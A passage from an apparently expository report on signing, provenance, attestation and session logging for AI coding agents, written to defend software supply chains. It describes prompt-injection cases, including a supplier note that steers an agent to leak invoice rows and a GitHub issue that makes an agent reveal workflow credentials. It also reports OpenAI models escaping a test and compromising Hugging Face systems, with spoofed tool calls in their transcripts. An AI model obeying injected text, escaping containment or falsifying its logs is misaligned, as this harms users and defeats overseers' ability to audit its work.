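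Checking it might not have been easy. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, explain that wallets often present requests as long strings of characters or technical data fields. In their survey of 50 wallet users, 64% mainly trusted a familiar wallet or brand, and only 32% relied on contract data they could verify. In a separate study of 30 people shown simulated signing screens, 40% agreed to sign a phishing request.

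Code signing has the same gap between what the user sees and what gets signed. A developer may read the repair on a web page or in the agent's terminal, while the signing program signs the commit itself. The agent's description of the repair may also be wrong, even if nobody has tampered with the screen.

### Fewer and better prompts

One response to fatigue is to ask people less often. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and left people with fewer requests to handle. This looks like a much better safeguard than a tired user, even though about one dangerous command in nine got through. But if the user's key automatically signs any commit the check approves, the signature no longer shows that a person accepted that particular code.

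Another option is to keep asking the user for approval, but at better moments. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may think harder about a plan, or plans may need changing more often. In the billing job, a developer could discuss how the helper should handle ambiguous dates before the agent writes it, then review the finished change once instead of approving every edit.

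However, fewer requests mean that each one covers more code. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 55% of developers found large changes or changes to several files difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Re-signing a whole branch at the end cuts the number of prompts to one but leaves the same amount of code to review.

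A better prompt can at least draw the user's attention to what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where each step looks harmless but the combination is forbidden. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

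The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and asked each for 12 decisions. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions with a full log of events lowered it to 32.5%. The fourth prompt had the same facts as the log but joined them into a statement of the consequence, for instance that the attachment contained data from the raw invoice rows. People who saw it approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

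Most of the improvement came from the extra information. The last step, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance. People spent a median of 33 seconds on the consequence prompt, compared with 16 on the short one, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Good prompts therefore need to be rare, or fatigue will probably return.

Faster review can also make people too sure of themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a new interface for checking agents' work on 12 employees of a large technology company. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, people found errors faster but became more confident when they were wrong.

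For code, the harder problem is finding the consequence to display. The system behind Hossain and colleagues' prompts records which files went into which others, so it can trace invoice rows to an attachment. But such records can't reveal that a parser has swapped days and months. Someone would have to find that mistake by reading or testing the code before a prompt could include it.

### A display the agent cannot alter

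*How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, recommends recomputing a transaction's hash on a separate, secure computer and comparing it byte by byte with the hash on the hardware wallet. An attacker would then have to compromise both machines in the same way. The procedure is much more practical for a few large transfers a month than for dozens of commits a day.

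*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) aims for the same protection in a form people can read. When an agent working in a web browser asks for approval, the description $d$ that the user sees usually depends on labels from the web page and text from the model, both of which an attacker may influence. The design instead computes

$$d = g(\theta(a), I),$$

where $\theta(a)$ stands for the true details of action $a$, such as the recipient and the amount, and $I$ is the user's original instruction. The browser shows the result in a part of its window that the page cannot change.

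Passkeys don't provide this protection by themselves, because a passkey device signs a challenge without displaying it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten agent systems and found that none produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. In Ganesan's design, too, the user has to trust the software that turns the mandate or the action into readable text.

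In an experiment with 128 people, Qin and Duan found that plain-language explanations of wallet requests made people better at identifying risky requests and reduced the mental effort required.

A payment has only a few details that matter, and they fit on a phone screen, whereas the details of a commit are all the lines it changes. A prompt that shows only the command to be run can mislead even when it is accurate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code that script contains. Such uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports of agent trouble that the study examined.

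A trusted display of the whole repair would solve the substitution problem. Combined with a payload commitment, which fixes the hash of the approved content before the agent can change it, the display would ensure that the user signs the version on the screen. However, if that version is 3,000 lines long, the user may still sign it after reading very little of it.

### Limits on action and time

A mandate can reduce the harm from a bad approval even if nobody reads the code. An agent with permission only to push to one branch until Friday can't publish a package, and it can't push anything after Friday. *Mandato* (2026), another design for signed mandates, extends this to agents that hand work to other agents. Each new mandate must be at least as narrow as the one above it, and an action that needs a person's confirmation at the top can't become automatic further down. A service checks every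 signature in the chain.

People may not write mandates tight enough to benefit from them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

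The people with standing rules blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who decided every time. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Fewer prompts (10.9 on average instead of 18) did not lead to better decisions.

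The study used everyday tasks and unsigned rules. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Developers might write stricter rules for their own repositories. But Ganesan's mandates contain the same option to ask later, and a cautious developer could easily choose it for most actions.

Software could instead propose a mandate based on what the user has approved before. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of a real preference. It also notes that agents can respect every permission and still do more than the task called for. For example, an agent asked to fix the date parser in a billing repository might also rewrite the invoice format, all on the permitted branch.

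Time limits are particularly weak for code because they end the agent's authority but leave the code in place. If the agent saves the date helper an hour before its mandate expires, other agents may load it for months. Once the repair is part of the billing program, it runs with that program's access to customer records, no matter how little access the mandate gave the agent that wrote it.

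## When the platform or build service signs

A company can also leave signing to the service that hosts its code or builds its programs. Developers then have no key to look after, and an agent can't leak one. The service can sign thousands of commits a day, but its evidence about each one usually covers only where the code came from and which steps it went through.

### Copilot's unsigned commits

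GitHub's Copilot cloud agent takes a task, works on it on GitHub's servers and opens a pull request with the result. Until April 2026 it didn't sign its commits, so it couldn't work in any repository with GitHub's "Require signed commits" rule. safnet's *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* describes how one team dealt with this in June 2025. The team found no setting that made the agent sign, although Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, already could. It also found no way to exempt the agent from the rule, so it switched the rule off. safnet considered this acceptable because the team relied mainly on code review and automated scanning, and GitHub still signed the final merge.

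Since March 2026, the message of each commit by GitHub's Copilot coding agent has included a permanent link to the session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. The commit also names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. A reviewer puzzled by a change to the date parser can open the log and look for the reason.

Signing followed in April, and repositories that require signatures now accept the agent's commits. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* says the "Verified" badge shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it. If Copilot repairs the date parser, the badge is therefore evidence that the repair came from GitHub's agent service. GitHub does not claim that anyone read the repair or that the parser now handles dates correctly. The signature also covers the commit message,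 so nobody can change the link to the session log undetected. It does not cover the log, which stays on GitHub's servers.

### Author names that anyone can type

Anyone making an unsigned commit can name someone else as its author. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines a fake commit in the name of the chief executive of Vercel, a web hosting company. The name, email address, date and message are all free text. The commit's identifier is a hash of its contents, so any later change would change the identifier, but the hash isn't evidence of who made the commit.

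The safnet post demonstrates a similar forgery, a commit in Copilot's name that GitHub displayed as the agent's work. The fake had no "Verified" badge, as the post points out, but Copilot's real commits had none at the time either, so the missing badge could not have exposed it. Now that Copilot signs all its commits, one in its name without a badge is suspicious.

SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* reports that in April 2026, Manifold Security showed that an AI code reviewer using Claude accepted malicious code because the commit appeared to come from a trusted developer. One demonstration doesn't show how often AI reviewers make this mistake. Requiring signed commits makes such a forgery harder, but the reviewer's software still has to check that the signer is the person named as author, because Git records the author and the committer separately.

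### Signing without a lasting key

Build services increasingly sign packages through Sigstore, an open-source project that replaces long-lived signing keys with keys that exist for a few minutes. Many teams don't sign at all because long-lived keys are so much trouble to store and replace, according to Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026). Suppose the company publishes the date helper as a package, using a workflow on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. Signing then takes five steps:

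1. The workflow obtains an identity token from GitHub, a short-lived signed statement that names the repository and the workflow.
2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token. It then issues a certificate that ties a newly generated public key to the workflow for about ten minutes.
3. The workflow signs the package with the matching private key.
4. The signature and certificate go into Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but never deletes old ones.
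5. The workflow discards the private key.

Write $(sk_e, pk_e)$ for the temporary key pair, $\mathit{id}$ for the identity in the certificate and $[t_0, t_1]$ for the period in which the certificate is valid. The signature on package $m$ is $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_e, H(m))$. A recipient first checks Fulcio's signature on the certificate and then requires

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_e, H(m), \sigma) = \text{accept}, \qquad t \in [t_0, t_1], \qquad \mathit{id} = \mathit{id}_{\text{expected}}.$$

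Here $t$ is the signing time, as shown by Rekor or a separate timestamp service. An ordinary signature lacks this trustworthy date, which lets people verify the package years after the certificate expired. The last condition is easy to forget. Anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid certificate for their own workflow, so a recipient who doesn't compare identities will accept a stranger's package.

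The public log also lets a company look for signatures in its name that don't match any of its builds. The log can't prevent such signatures, but it makes misuse harder to hide.

Red Hat uses this process for agent cards, which describe agents to other agents. Its software checks the signature, the expected repository and workflow, and the log entry before it accepts a signed card. To let teams adopt signing gradually, it accepts cards without a Sigstore signature even when enforcement is on. If someone replaced a signed card with an unsigned one, the replacement would therefore pass until the company closed that exception. Red Hat also cautions that a card from a trusted pipeline may list skills the agent doesn't have.

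This method is called "keyless", although GitHub still needs a long-lived key to sign identity tokens and Fulcio needs one to sign certificates. The identity token takes the place of the company's old signing key, because anyone who has it can get a certificate in the workflow's name. A thief now has to reach the workflow while it is running, instead of copying a file from a developer's laptop.

### The build levels and the signing secret

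Build services can also sign provenance, a record of which source code and build steps produced a package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how far a recipient can rely on such records.

| Level | What it requires | What it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes and missing documentation |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform and an authenticated record | Impostor packages from another source |
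| Build L3 | Isolation between builds, and a signing secret that build steps cannot reach | Tampering by code that runs inside a build |

SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the standard, explains the two upper levels by whom the recipient has to trust. At L2 that is every developer who can influence the build, and at L3 it is the platform instead. The platform must prevent a build from reaching the secret used to sign provenance, from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, and from leaving anything behind that could influence a later build.

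The rule about the signing secret matters because a build runs code from many people. Building the date helper might involve a compiler, a test framework and dozens of other packages, any of which could be malicious. If build code could reach the secret, the signed record would be only as reliable as the least trustworthy package.

On GitHub, developers can reach L3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. Fewer people can then falsify a record, but whoever controls the shared workflow still has to be trustworthy.

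### Valid provenance on malicious packages

The Shai-Hulud worm first spread through npm in September 2025. On 11 May 2026, attackers used a variant called Mini Shai-Hulud against TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026). The worm then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. GitLab's advisory describes the payload as credential-stealing malware published under a trusted identity.

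The attackers ran their code inside TanStack's own release workflow and took its identity token. With the token, they obtained real Sigstore certificates and npm provenance for their packages. The provenance correctly named the repository, workflow and branch, so a recipient who compared those details with the expected values would have accepted the malware.

Several reports described the provenance as Build L3, but SLSA points out that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, which doesn't require isolation. The attack depended on a cache shared between workflows and a token that code inside the build could reach, and L3 rules out both. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its claim that an L3 platform would have stopped this attack follows fairly directly from those two facts. L3 would not have corrected the workflow setting that first let an outsider's code run with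 the project's privileges, and that setting could have exposed other credentials.

A simpler check, whether the workflow run succeeded, might have limited the damage. TanStack's own tests caught a problem, so both runs failed, but the packages still appeared on npm. SLSA estimates that monitoring for packages from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. The standard tools for verifying provenance don't include this check.

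Another safeguard would be independent rebuilding, in which a second organisation builds the package from the same public source on its own machines and compares the result with the published version. A clean rebuild of a TanStack package would not have matched the malicious version, because the malware had entered during the build. The comparison works only when the same source always produces the same bytes.

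### When an agent runs the build

Companies also run agents inside these workflows, for example to sort bug reports or review changes. GitHub designed its workflows for predictable jobs such as running tests and deploying programs (Microsoft, 2026), but an agent's behaviour depends partly on the text it reads. Microsoft warns that someone who can influence the agent may be able to steer it towards sensitive files in the build environment.

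The security researcher RyotaK found a flaw in the Claude Code action, which runs Anthropic's agent in GitHub workflows. A bug report with hidden instructions could make the agent reveal the credentials for requesting an identity token. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, that token could be exchanged for another with write access to the repository's code and workflows. Anthropic's repository for the action ran the same vulnerable workflow, and thousands of projects used its code. Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days of disclosure.

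TanStack's attackers had to get their own code to run in a build. If the workflow includes an agent, attackers may only need to get it to read a paragraph of text. The L3 rule should therefore apply to everything the agent does in the workflow, as it does to any build step, so that the agent can access neither the signing secret nor the means of requesting an identity token.

If an agent builds the date helper on a platform that follows this rule, a misled agent can't sign a false record, but it can still alter the helper before the platform signs. The provenance would then correctly show that the expected workflow built the package from the expected repository, even though the package was malicious. Independent rebuilding might not reveal the change either, because an agent may produce slightly different output every time.

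A company can avoid much of this by having the agent commit the helper to the repository and having a separate workflow, with no agent in it, build and sign the package from that commit. Everything the agent contributed is then in the source code, where a reviewer can read it and from which a third party can independently rebuild the package. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code keeps signing keys outside the agent's sandbox for a similar reason. GitHub's announcement about Copilot leaves open whether the agent's working environment can reach the key that signs its commits.

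### A ten-minute certificate that kept working

Keyless signing also depends on the certificate expiring. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw that broke this assumption. Sigstore accepted a defective kind of public key for which the signature check succeeds on any file, and its handling of timestamps meant that an expired certificate could still be used to validate new files. An attacker with one stolen identity token could therefore have kept forging valid signatures indefinitely.

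The signature scheme's unforgeability doesn't help here because it assumes the key pair belongs to an honest signer, and the attacker supplied this key. Discarding the private key after ten minutes doesn't help either if signatures can pass verification without one.

An attacker needed a valid identity token to exploit the flaw, so it did not let strangers sign as any company they liked. But it made token theft much more serious, because a thief who held a token only briefly, as TanStack's attackers did, could have gained a lasting ability to sign in the workflow's name.

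Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, having found it with an AI system that probes running software for weaknesses. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for its Go, Rust and Python software the same day, but a company that runs its own signature checks still has to install them. According to Chainguard, tools that test one component at a time miss the problem because neither the key handling nor the timestamp design was broken on its own.

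### Assistants that never checked a signature

Provenance protects only recipients who check it, and agents now install much of the software that developers use. Kalu and Davis expect signatures to let agents check each component automatically. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether coding assistants do this without being told to.

Shan chose six research programs, three for supercomputers and three for quantum computing, and made nine versions of each. One version had no added security information. Five others had a list of software components, a signed release, signed build provenance, a statement of the project's official channels, or all four. In two more, the signature or the provenance came from the wrong issuer. The last version reproduced contradictions in the project's own metadata. In each trial, an assistant received one version and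 a request to install it. Shan deposited the full plan before the first trial and scored the assistants on the files they opened and the commands they ran, not on what they said they had done.

In 9 of the 1,920 trials (0.5%), the assistant opened one of the added files before it installed the program or ended the session. The assistants never ran a command to verify anything, so they had no chance of noticing a wrong issuer. Adding security information made no measurable difference. Assistants opened it in 8 of the 1,344 trials where it was present and free of planted contradictions, and showed no such behaviour in the 384 trials without it. They also opened none in the 192 trials that offered all four kinds at once.

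The overall percentage understates how often Claude Sonnet 5 opened a file. It accounted for all nine cases, which is 2.5% of its 360 trials. Another 1,200 trials used Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model that ran on a personal computer and took only about two steps per trial, so it explored little. Without that model, the overall rate would be 1.25%. More capable models did no better in a smaller follow-up. Claude Fable 5 opened nothing in 50 trials, GPT-5.6 opened nothing in 72, and Kimi K2.6 opened one file in 72. None of them verified anything either.

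Making the assistant ask for approval before each command didn't help. Assistants opened a file in 3 of 960 trials with the approval step and 6 of 960 without it. A script granted every request, so this comparison can't show what an attentive person would have achieved by refusing.

The setup may have discouraged checking. The assistants installed a local copy they had been given, which could seem safer than a download, and they had no network access, so they could not consult a public log. Shan also used only one prompt for each version of the assistant software. The rate might be higher for packages from a registry. Still, the assistants never checked a signature in 2,114 trials, including the follow-up, which is strong evidence that these models don't do so on their own initiative.

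Shan concludes that the software around the model should check signatures before every installation. Toolmark already does this for skills. Shan did not test an assistant with such a check, so its effect on installations remains unmeasured.

Many websites publish files called llms.txt to guide language models. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,265 of these files, 120 of which pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and supplied packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed. According to the records, agents including Claude, Codex and Hermes had taken part in the installations.

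Checking for a valid signature would not have stopped those installations, because the researchers could have signed their own packages. An agent's software would also have needed a list of packages or publishers that the company had approved.

### Depending on the platform

The strongest argument for platform custody is that it can keep the key away from both the agent and the developer's laptop. Malware that collects files from a laptop, as in the Nx theft, would not find Copilot's signing key there. Platform custody also gives small teams signed commits and packages without requiring them to learn to manage keys. This probably matters more in practice than the finer differences between schemes, since many of these teams would likely sign nothing otherwise.

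A platform can also respond to a compromise for all its users at once. After the Nx theft, most leaked GitHub tokens kept working until GitHub revoked them in bulk. If someone misused Copilot's signing service, GitHub could suspend it for everyone, whereas companies with their own agent keys would each have to notice the problem and act.

Revocation does less for signatures that already exist. GitHub's badges stay on old commits after the key's owner revokes the key. The Sigstore certificates behind the malicious TanStack packages soon expired anyway. Genuine TanStack releases carried the same workflow identity as the malicious ones, so recipients could not reject that identity without rejecting good packages too. They needed a list of the bad versions.

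The same centralisation increases the damage when something goes wrong. A stolen agent key exposes one agent's skills, but misuse of a platform's signing service could affect every project that relies on it. The intruders who breached Adobe in 2012 needed only control of a build server that was allowed to request signatures. The Sigstore flaw affected software in three programming languages, but because the system was shared, the maintainers could repair all three on the same day.

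Dependence on one company is harder to fix. For a Copilot commit, GitHub hosts the repository, runs the agent, signs the result, stores the session log and displays the badge. If GitHub attributed a commit to the wrong session, an outsider would have little independent evidence to dispute it. A company that moves its repository elsewhere can take the signed commits with it, but GitHub's verification record stays on GitHub, as do the session logs unless the company exports them.

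Public logs and independent rebuilds reduce this dependence for packages, because other people can inspect the signing record and repeat the build. They help less with the commit. Rebuilding the billing program from Copilot's repair would reproduce any mistake in how the program reads 03/04/2026, and would add no evidence about which agent wrote the repair.

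## Signed evidence of what ran and how the code was made

Build provenance starts from a commit, after the agent has written the code. Evidence of how the agent wrote it has to come from the machine that ran the agent or from a record of the session. Both can be signed, and the value of the signature again depends on who could have used the key.

### Checking another machine's software

Remote attestation lets one computer check what software another is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9334, defines a common vocabulary for it. The computer being checked, called the attester, produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to let the computer onto a network.

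Suppose the company wants to accept commits only from its approved agent program. The check could run like this:

1. The verifier sends the agent's machine a fresh random number $n$, known as a nonce.
2. A protected component of the machine hashes the software there. The resulting hashes $m_1, \dots, m_k$ are the measurements.
3. The component signs the measurements and the nonce with a device key $sk_D$, which the manufacturer vouches for.
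4. The verifier checks the signature and compares each measurement with a set $R_i$ of expected values.
5. The relying party, here the service that receives commits, accepts or refuses the agent's work.

In symbols, the machine computes $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_D, H(m_1, \dots, m_k, n))$, and the verifier requires

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_D, H(m_1, \dots, m_k, n), \sigma) = \text{accept} \quad \text{and} \quad m_i \in R_i \ \text{for every } i.$$

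The nonce stops the machine from sending an old report. It doesn't show exactly when the component took the measurements, and the software could change just after the report.

The measurements are taken in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system. That program measures the core of the operating system, which could then measure the agent's program. No layer may alter the measurement that the layer below recorded of it. A TPM, discussed earlier as a place to store signing keys, doesn't take measurements itself. Other software has to send it the measurements, so its signature is only as reliable as that software.

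### A misled agent passes the check

Measurements could cover the agent's program, settings, standing instructions and list of tools. They would expose a substituted program, which a signing key alone can't do. The model is harder to cover. If the agent runs on a laptop and sends requests to a model on a provider's servers, the laptop's measurements cover only the program that sends them, so the provider would have to attest its own machines too.

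Attestation also doesn't show why the agent wrote a particular line. If a supplier's file leads the agent to add code that leaks credentials, the agent's program and settings haven't changed, so every measurement still matches. And a report about the machine is tied to the repair only if the attested software also signs the commit with a key that other software can't use.

### Enclaves and forged attestations

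On an ordinary computer, an administrator may be able to alter a program after the measurement. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), often called enclaves, are meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, isolates it from the rest of the machine and signs an attestation of what it loaded. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has one for the graphics processors that run AI models. According to *TEE.fail*, Georgia Tech's page on an attack against these products, they are supposed to protect data and ensure correct computation on servers that the user doesn't control.

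An enclave would suit a contractor that runs agents on its own server and wants to show clients which agent did the work. However, two attacks published in autumn 2025 require physical access to the server, which the contractor has.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, summarises two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail. In WireTap, disclosed on 30 September, researchers extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment. They could then sign false attestations that passed Intel's standard verification software. TEE.fail, disclosed on 28 October, extended the result to newer memory and to TDX, and took about 15 minutes. The researchers forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements that still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

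TEE.fail also worked against SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could use the stolen keys to compromise Nvidia's protection as well, and so run AI workloads outside any enclave. Keeping the machines up to date did not prevent the attack. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), describe taking attestation keys "from fully updated machines in trusted status".

Another attack from 2025, BadAML, worked through software. The computer hosting a protected virtual machine supplies it with data at start-up, and malicious data could give the host access to the protected memory. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on AMD hardware. Measuring the start-up data would help, but according to the forum post, Google's cloud publishes no signed reference values to compare the measurements with.

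Intel and AMD said the physical attacks were outside what their products are meant to protect against. Intel assigned no vulnerability number, and AMD planned no firmware updates. SC Media reports that neither company intended to issue mitigations. According to the forum post, an update couldn't fix the memory encryption, so affected chips will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

The remaining defense is physical security. A large cloud provider's guards and access controls make such an attack difficult, but an attestation doesn't necessarily show where the machine is. According to the post, a TDX attestation on Google's cloud shows genuine Intel hardware and the expected firmware, but doesn't tie the machine to a Google building. Microsoft's Azure does provide such a link, but its hardware attestation measures Microsoft's own software layer instead of the customer's operating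 system. Intel has designed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for it had not shipped when the post appeared. The post's author works on a product that depends on enclaves and says the criticisms apply to it too.

Birkholz and colleagues had already noted that physical possession of a device makes some attacks possible, so a verifier may want to trust only devices its own organisation owns. A company checking agents on its own servers can do that, but the contractor's client can't and would be better off asking for the work to run in a cloud that neither party controls.

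### Proving the computation instead

A proof of execution relies on mathematics instead of a chip manufacturer's key, so extracting a key from a processor doesn't help anyone forge a proof. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to agents in *Binding Agent ID*. They object to ordinary agent keys because someone who steals one can run different code and still produce valid signatures. In their design, the agent's identity includes a cryptographic commitment to its program, $C_P$, which serves much the same purpose as a hash.

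The program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof $\pi$ along with the program's output. For public inputs $x$ and output $y$, anyone can run

$$\mathrm{Verify}(vk, C_P, x, y, \pi),$$

where $vk$ is a public verification key. If the check accepts, the committed program produced $y$ from $x$ and possibly some private inputs, which the proof doesn't reveal.

The first proof shows that an encoding of the user's face is close enough to a stored one. The second shows that the agent's configuration matches a hash registered on a blockchain. After that, each turn of the conversation gets its own proof. If $q_t$ is the user's request in turn $t$, $a_t$ the model's reply and $o_t$ the result of the tool the agent then used, the agent's state becomes

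$$S_t = (S_{t-1}, q_t, a_t, o_t).$$

The proof for turn $t$ also verifies the previous proof, so the last proof covers the whole session and nobody can reorder or replace a step.

Lin and colleagues timed a prototype on an Apple M1 computer:

| Step | Running it | Proving it | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the face | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms |
| Checking the configuration | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms |
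| First turn | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms |
| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms |

Checking a proof takes little time, but producing one took between about 1,700 and 2,600 times as long as running. That might be acceptable for a single purchase, the paper's example, but coding sessions are much longer. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) reports 20,577 tool calls in 45 coding sessions by one developer, or about 457 per session. If each call took one turn, and each turn took 38 seconds to prove, proving an average session would take nearly five hours.

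Those times leave out the language model, which runs on a remote server. The proof covers the encrypted connection to that server, so it shows that the reply came from, say, OpenAI, but not which model OpenAI ran or whether the model ran correctly. Lin and colleagues don't report how long it would take to prove a large model's own computation. If the ratio they measured applied, a reply that took ten seconds to generate would take roughly five to seven hours to prove. The ratio may not apply, because a large model does different arithmetic on much faster hardware.

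Other inputs have similar limits. The face proof shows that two encodings match, but not that a person was sitting at the camera. A supplier's file containing hidden instructions is still a valid input, and the proof would show that the approved agent processed it faithfully. Such a proof is stronger evidence of which program ran than an attestation from a machine in someone else's office, but it is no better as evidence that the repair reads dates correctly.

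### Why an agent's own log is weak evidence

To find out how the agent arrived at a repair, a reviewer needs a record of what the user asked, which files the agent read, which commands it ran and what they returned. The simplest source is the agent's own log. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) points out that the party producing such a log is also the party whose activity it records. A compromised or faulty agent can omit, change or invent entries, and its operator has no independent way to notice.

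Signing doesn't solve this if the agent can use the signing key or write to the log before it is signed. In *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, Santos (2026) describes a system that commits a hash of each step in a code's history to a public blockchain, at a modelled cost of less than half a cent per step. An outsider can detect later rewriting, backdating or deletion, and can tell which key made each entry. But Santos makes explicit that an operator can fabricate a prompt or a change before committing it.

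Figuera proposes that the service an agent acts on issue a receipt attesting to what it received. This would work well when the agent pushes the repair to GitHub. When the agent saves the date helper to a local folder, no service receives anything, so the evidence for that step has to come from something that monitors the agent.

### Tying the session to the commit

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes a format for such evidence. Both authors work at JFrog, which sells systems for storing and distributing software packages. They start from the premise that companies already keep agents' transcripts but usually can't trace a commit back to the sessions that produced it.

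In the design, a collector attached to the agent's software records prompts, the model's written reasoning, tool calls with their results, and replies. It uploads each session log $L_i$ to a registry. Once someone makes the commit $c$, the collector signs a statement

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk_R, H(c, H(L_1), \dots, H(L_k), d)\big),$$

where $sk_R$ is the collector's key and $d$ stands for details such as the model, the tools, the person responsible for the work and any reviewers. Before a merge or release, a separate gate checks the signature, makes sure that the statement concerns the right commit, and compares every log with its digest. It blocks the commit if anything is missing. On GitHub the check has to fail outright in that case, because GitHub treats a skipped check as satisfied.

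The collector, not the agent, signs the log, and both the log store and the key sit outside the tools the agent can call. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a collector records only what passes through it. A collector that subscribes to events from the agent's software misses anything the software doesn't emit an event for, and one on the network path to the model and tools misses calls that take another route. If a session bypasses the collector entirely, there is no log of it.

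Even a full transcript can mislead. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped an isolated test and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The reviewers found "tool-call spoofing" in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which suggests that some entries did not correspond to real tool calls. A collector should therefore record a tool's activity where the tool runs, rather than copy it from the transcript. The model's written reasoning also needs caution, because the log can preserve the reasons the model gave, but those may not be what led it to write a particular line.

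The most convincing use of signed statements is in investigating a failure. If a company learns that a tool was compromised, it can search for the sessions that used it and follow the statements to the affected commits. The logs need to last for this to work. In Khan and Kumar K S's data, when one session read a file that another had written, the read came a median of 8.8 days after the write, and only 4.5% of such reads came within ten minutes.

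Keeping complete logs for months can expose credentials. Khan and Kumar K S found strings resembling credentials in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions, including five distinct access tokens identified with high confidence. Agents had repeated secrets in their messages and passed them to commands. The researchers' prototype avoids this by storing no prompts, commands or file contents, but a reviewer then can't read what led to a change. JFrog's format lets a company delete a log later and keep the signed statement, which preserves the log's digest and the summary.

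Kainan and Hershman describe components but report no results from running them. They also suggest having a language model read the logs and sign a verdict on whether the agent kept to its task, though text that misled the agent could also mislead that model.

### Signing at the exits

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) puts the observer outside the agent's machine. Each job runs in a small virtual machine with no network card. Everything that enters or leaves passes through a few channels that the host computer controls: commands that the host starts, network connections, credentials, requests to a model, and the changed files. At each channel, the host program reports to Tracekit, a signing program that the agent can't reach. Tracekit decides whether to allow each command, connection or file change before it happens, and signs the decision.

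For the billing repair, the record would include the command that started the agent, each host it contacted, and the path and hash of every file it changed. The entries form a hash chain. Each entry covers the hash of the one before, so changing an early entry breaks every later link. Anyone can check the exported record without contacting the operator.

Missing entries would mislead as much as false ones, because a reader couldn't tell an action that never happened from one that nobody recorded. So Box refuses every further command and connection if Tracekit stops responding. If it loses a required record, it generally stops the job and records how many entries are missing.

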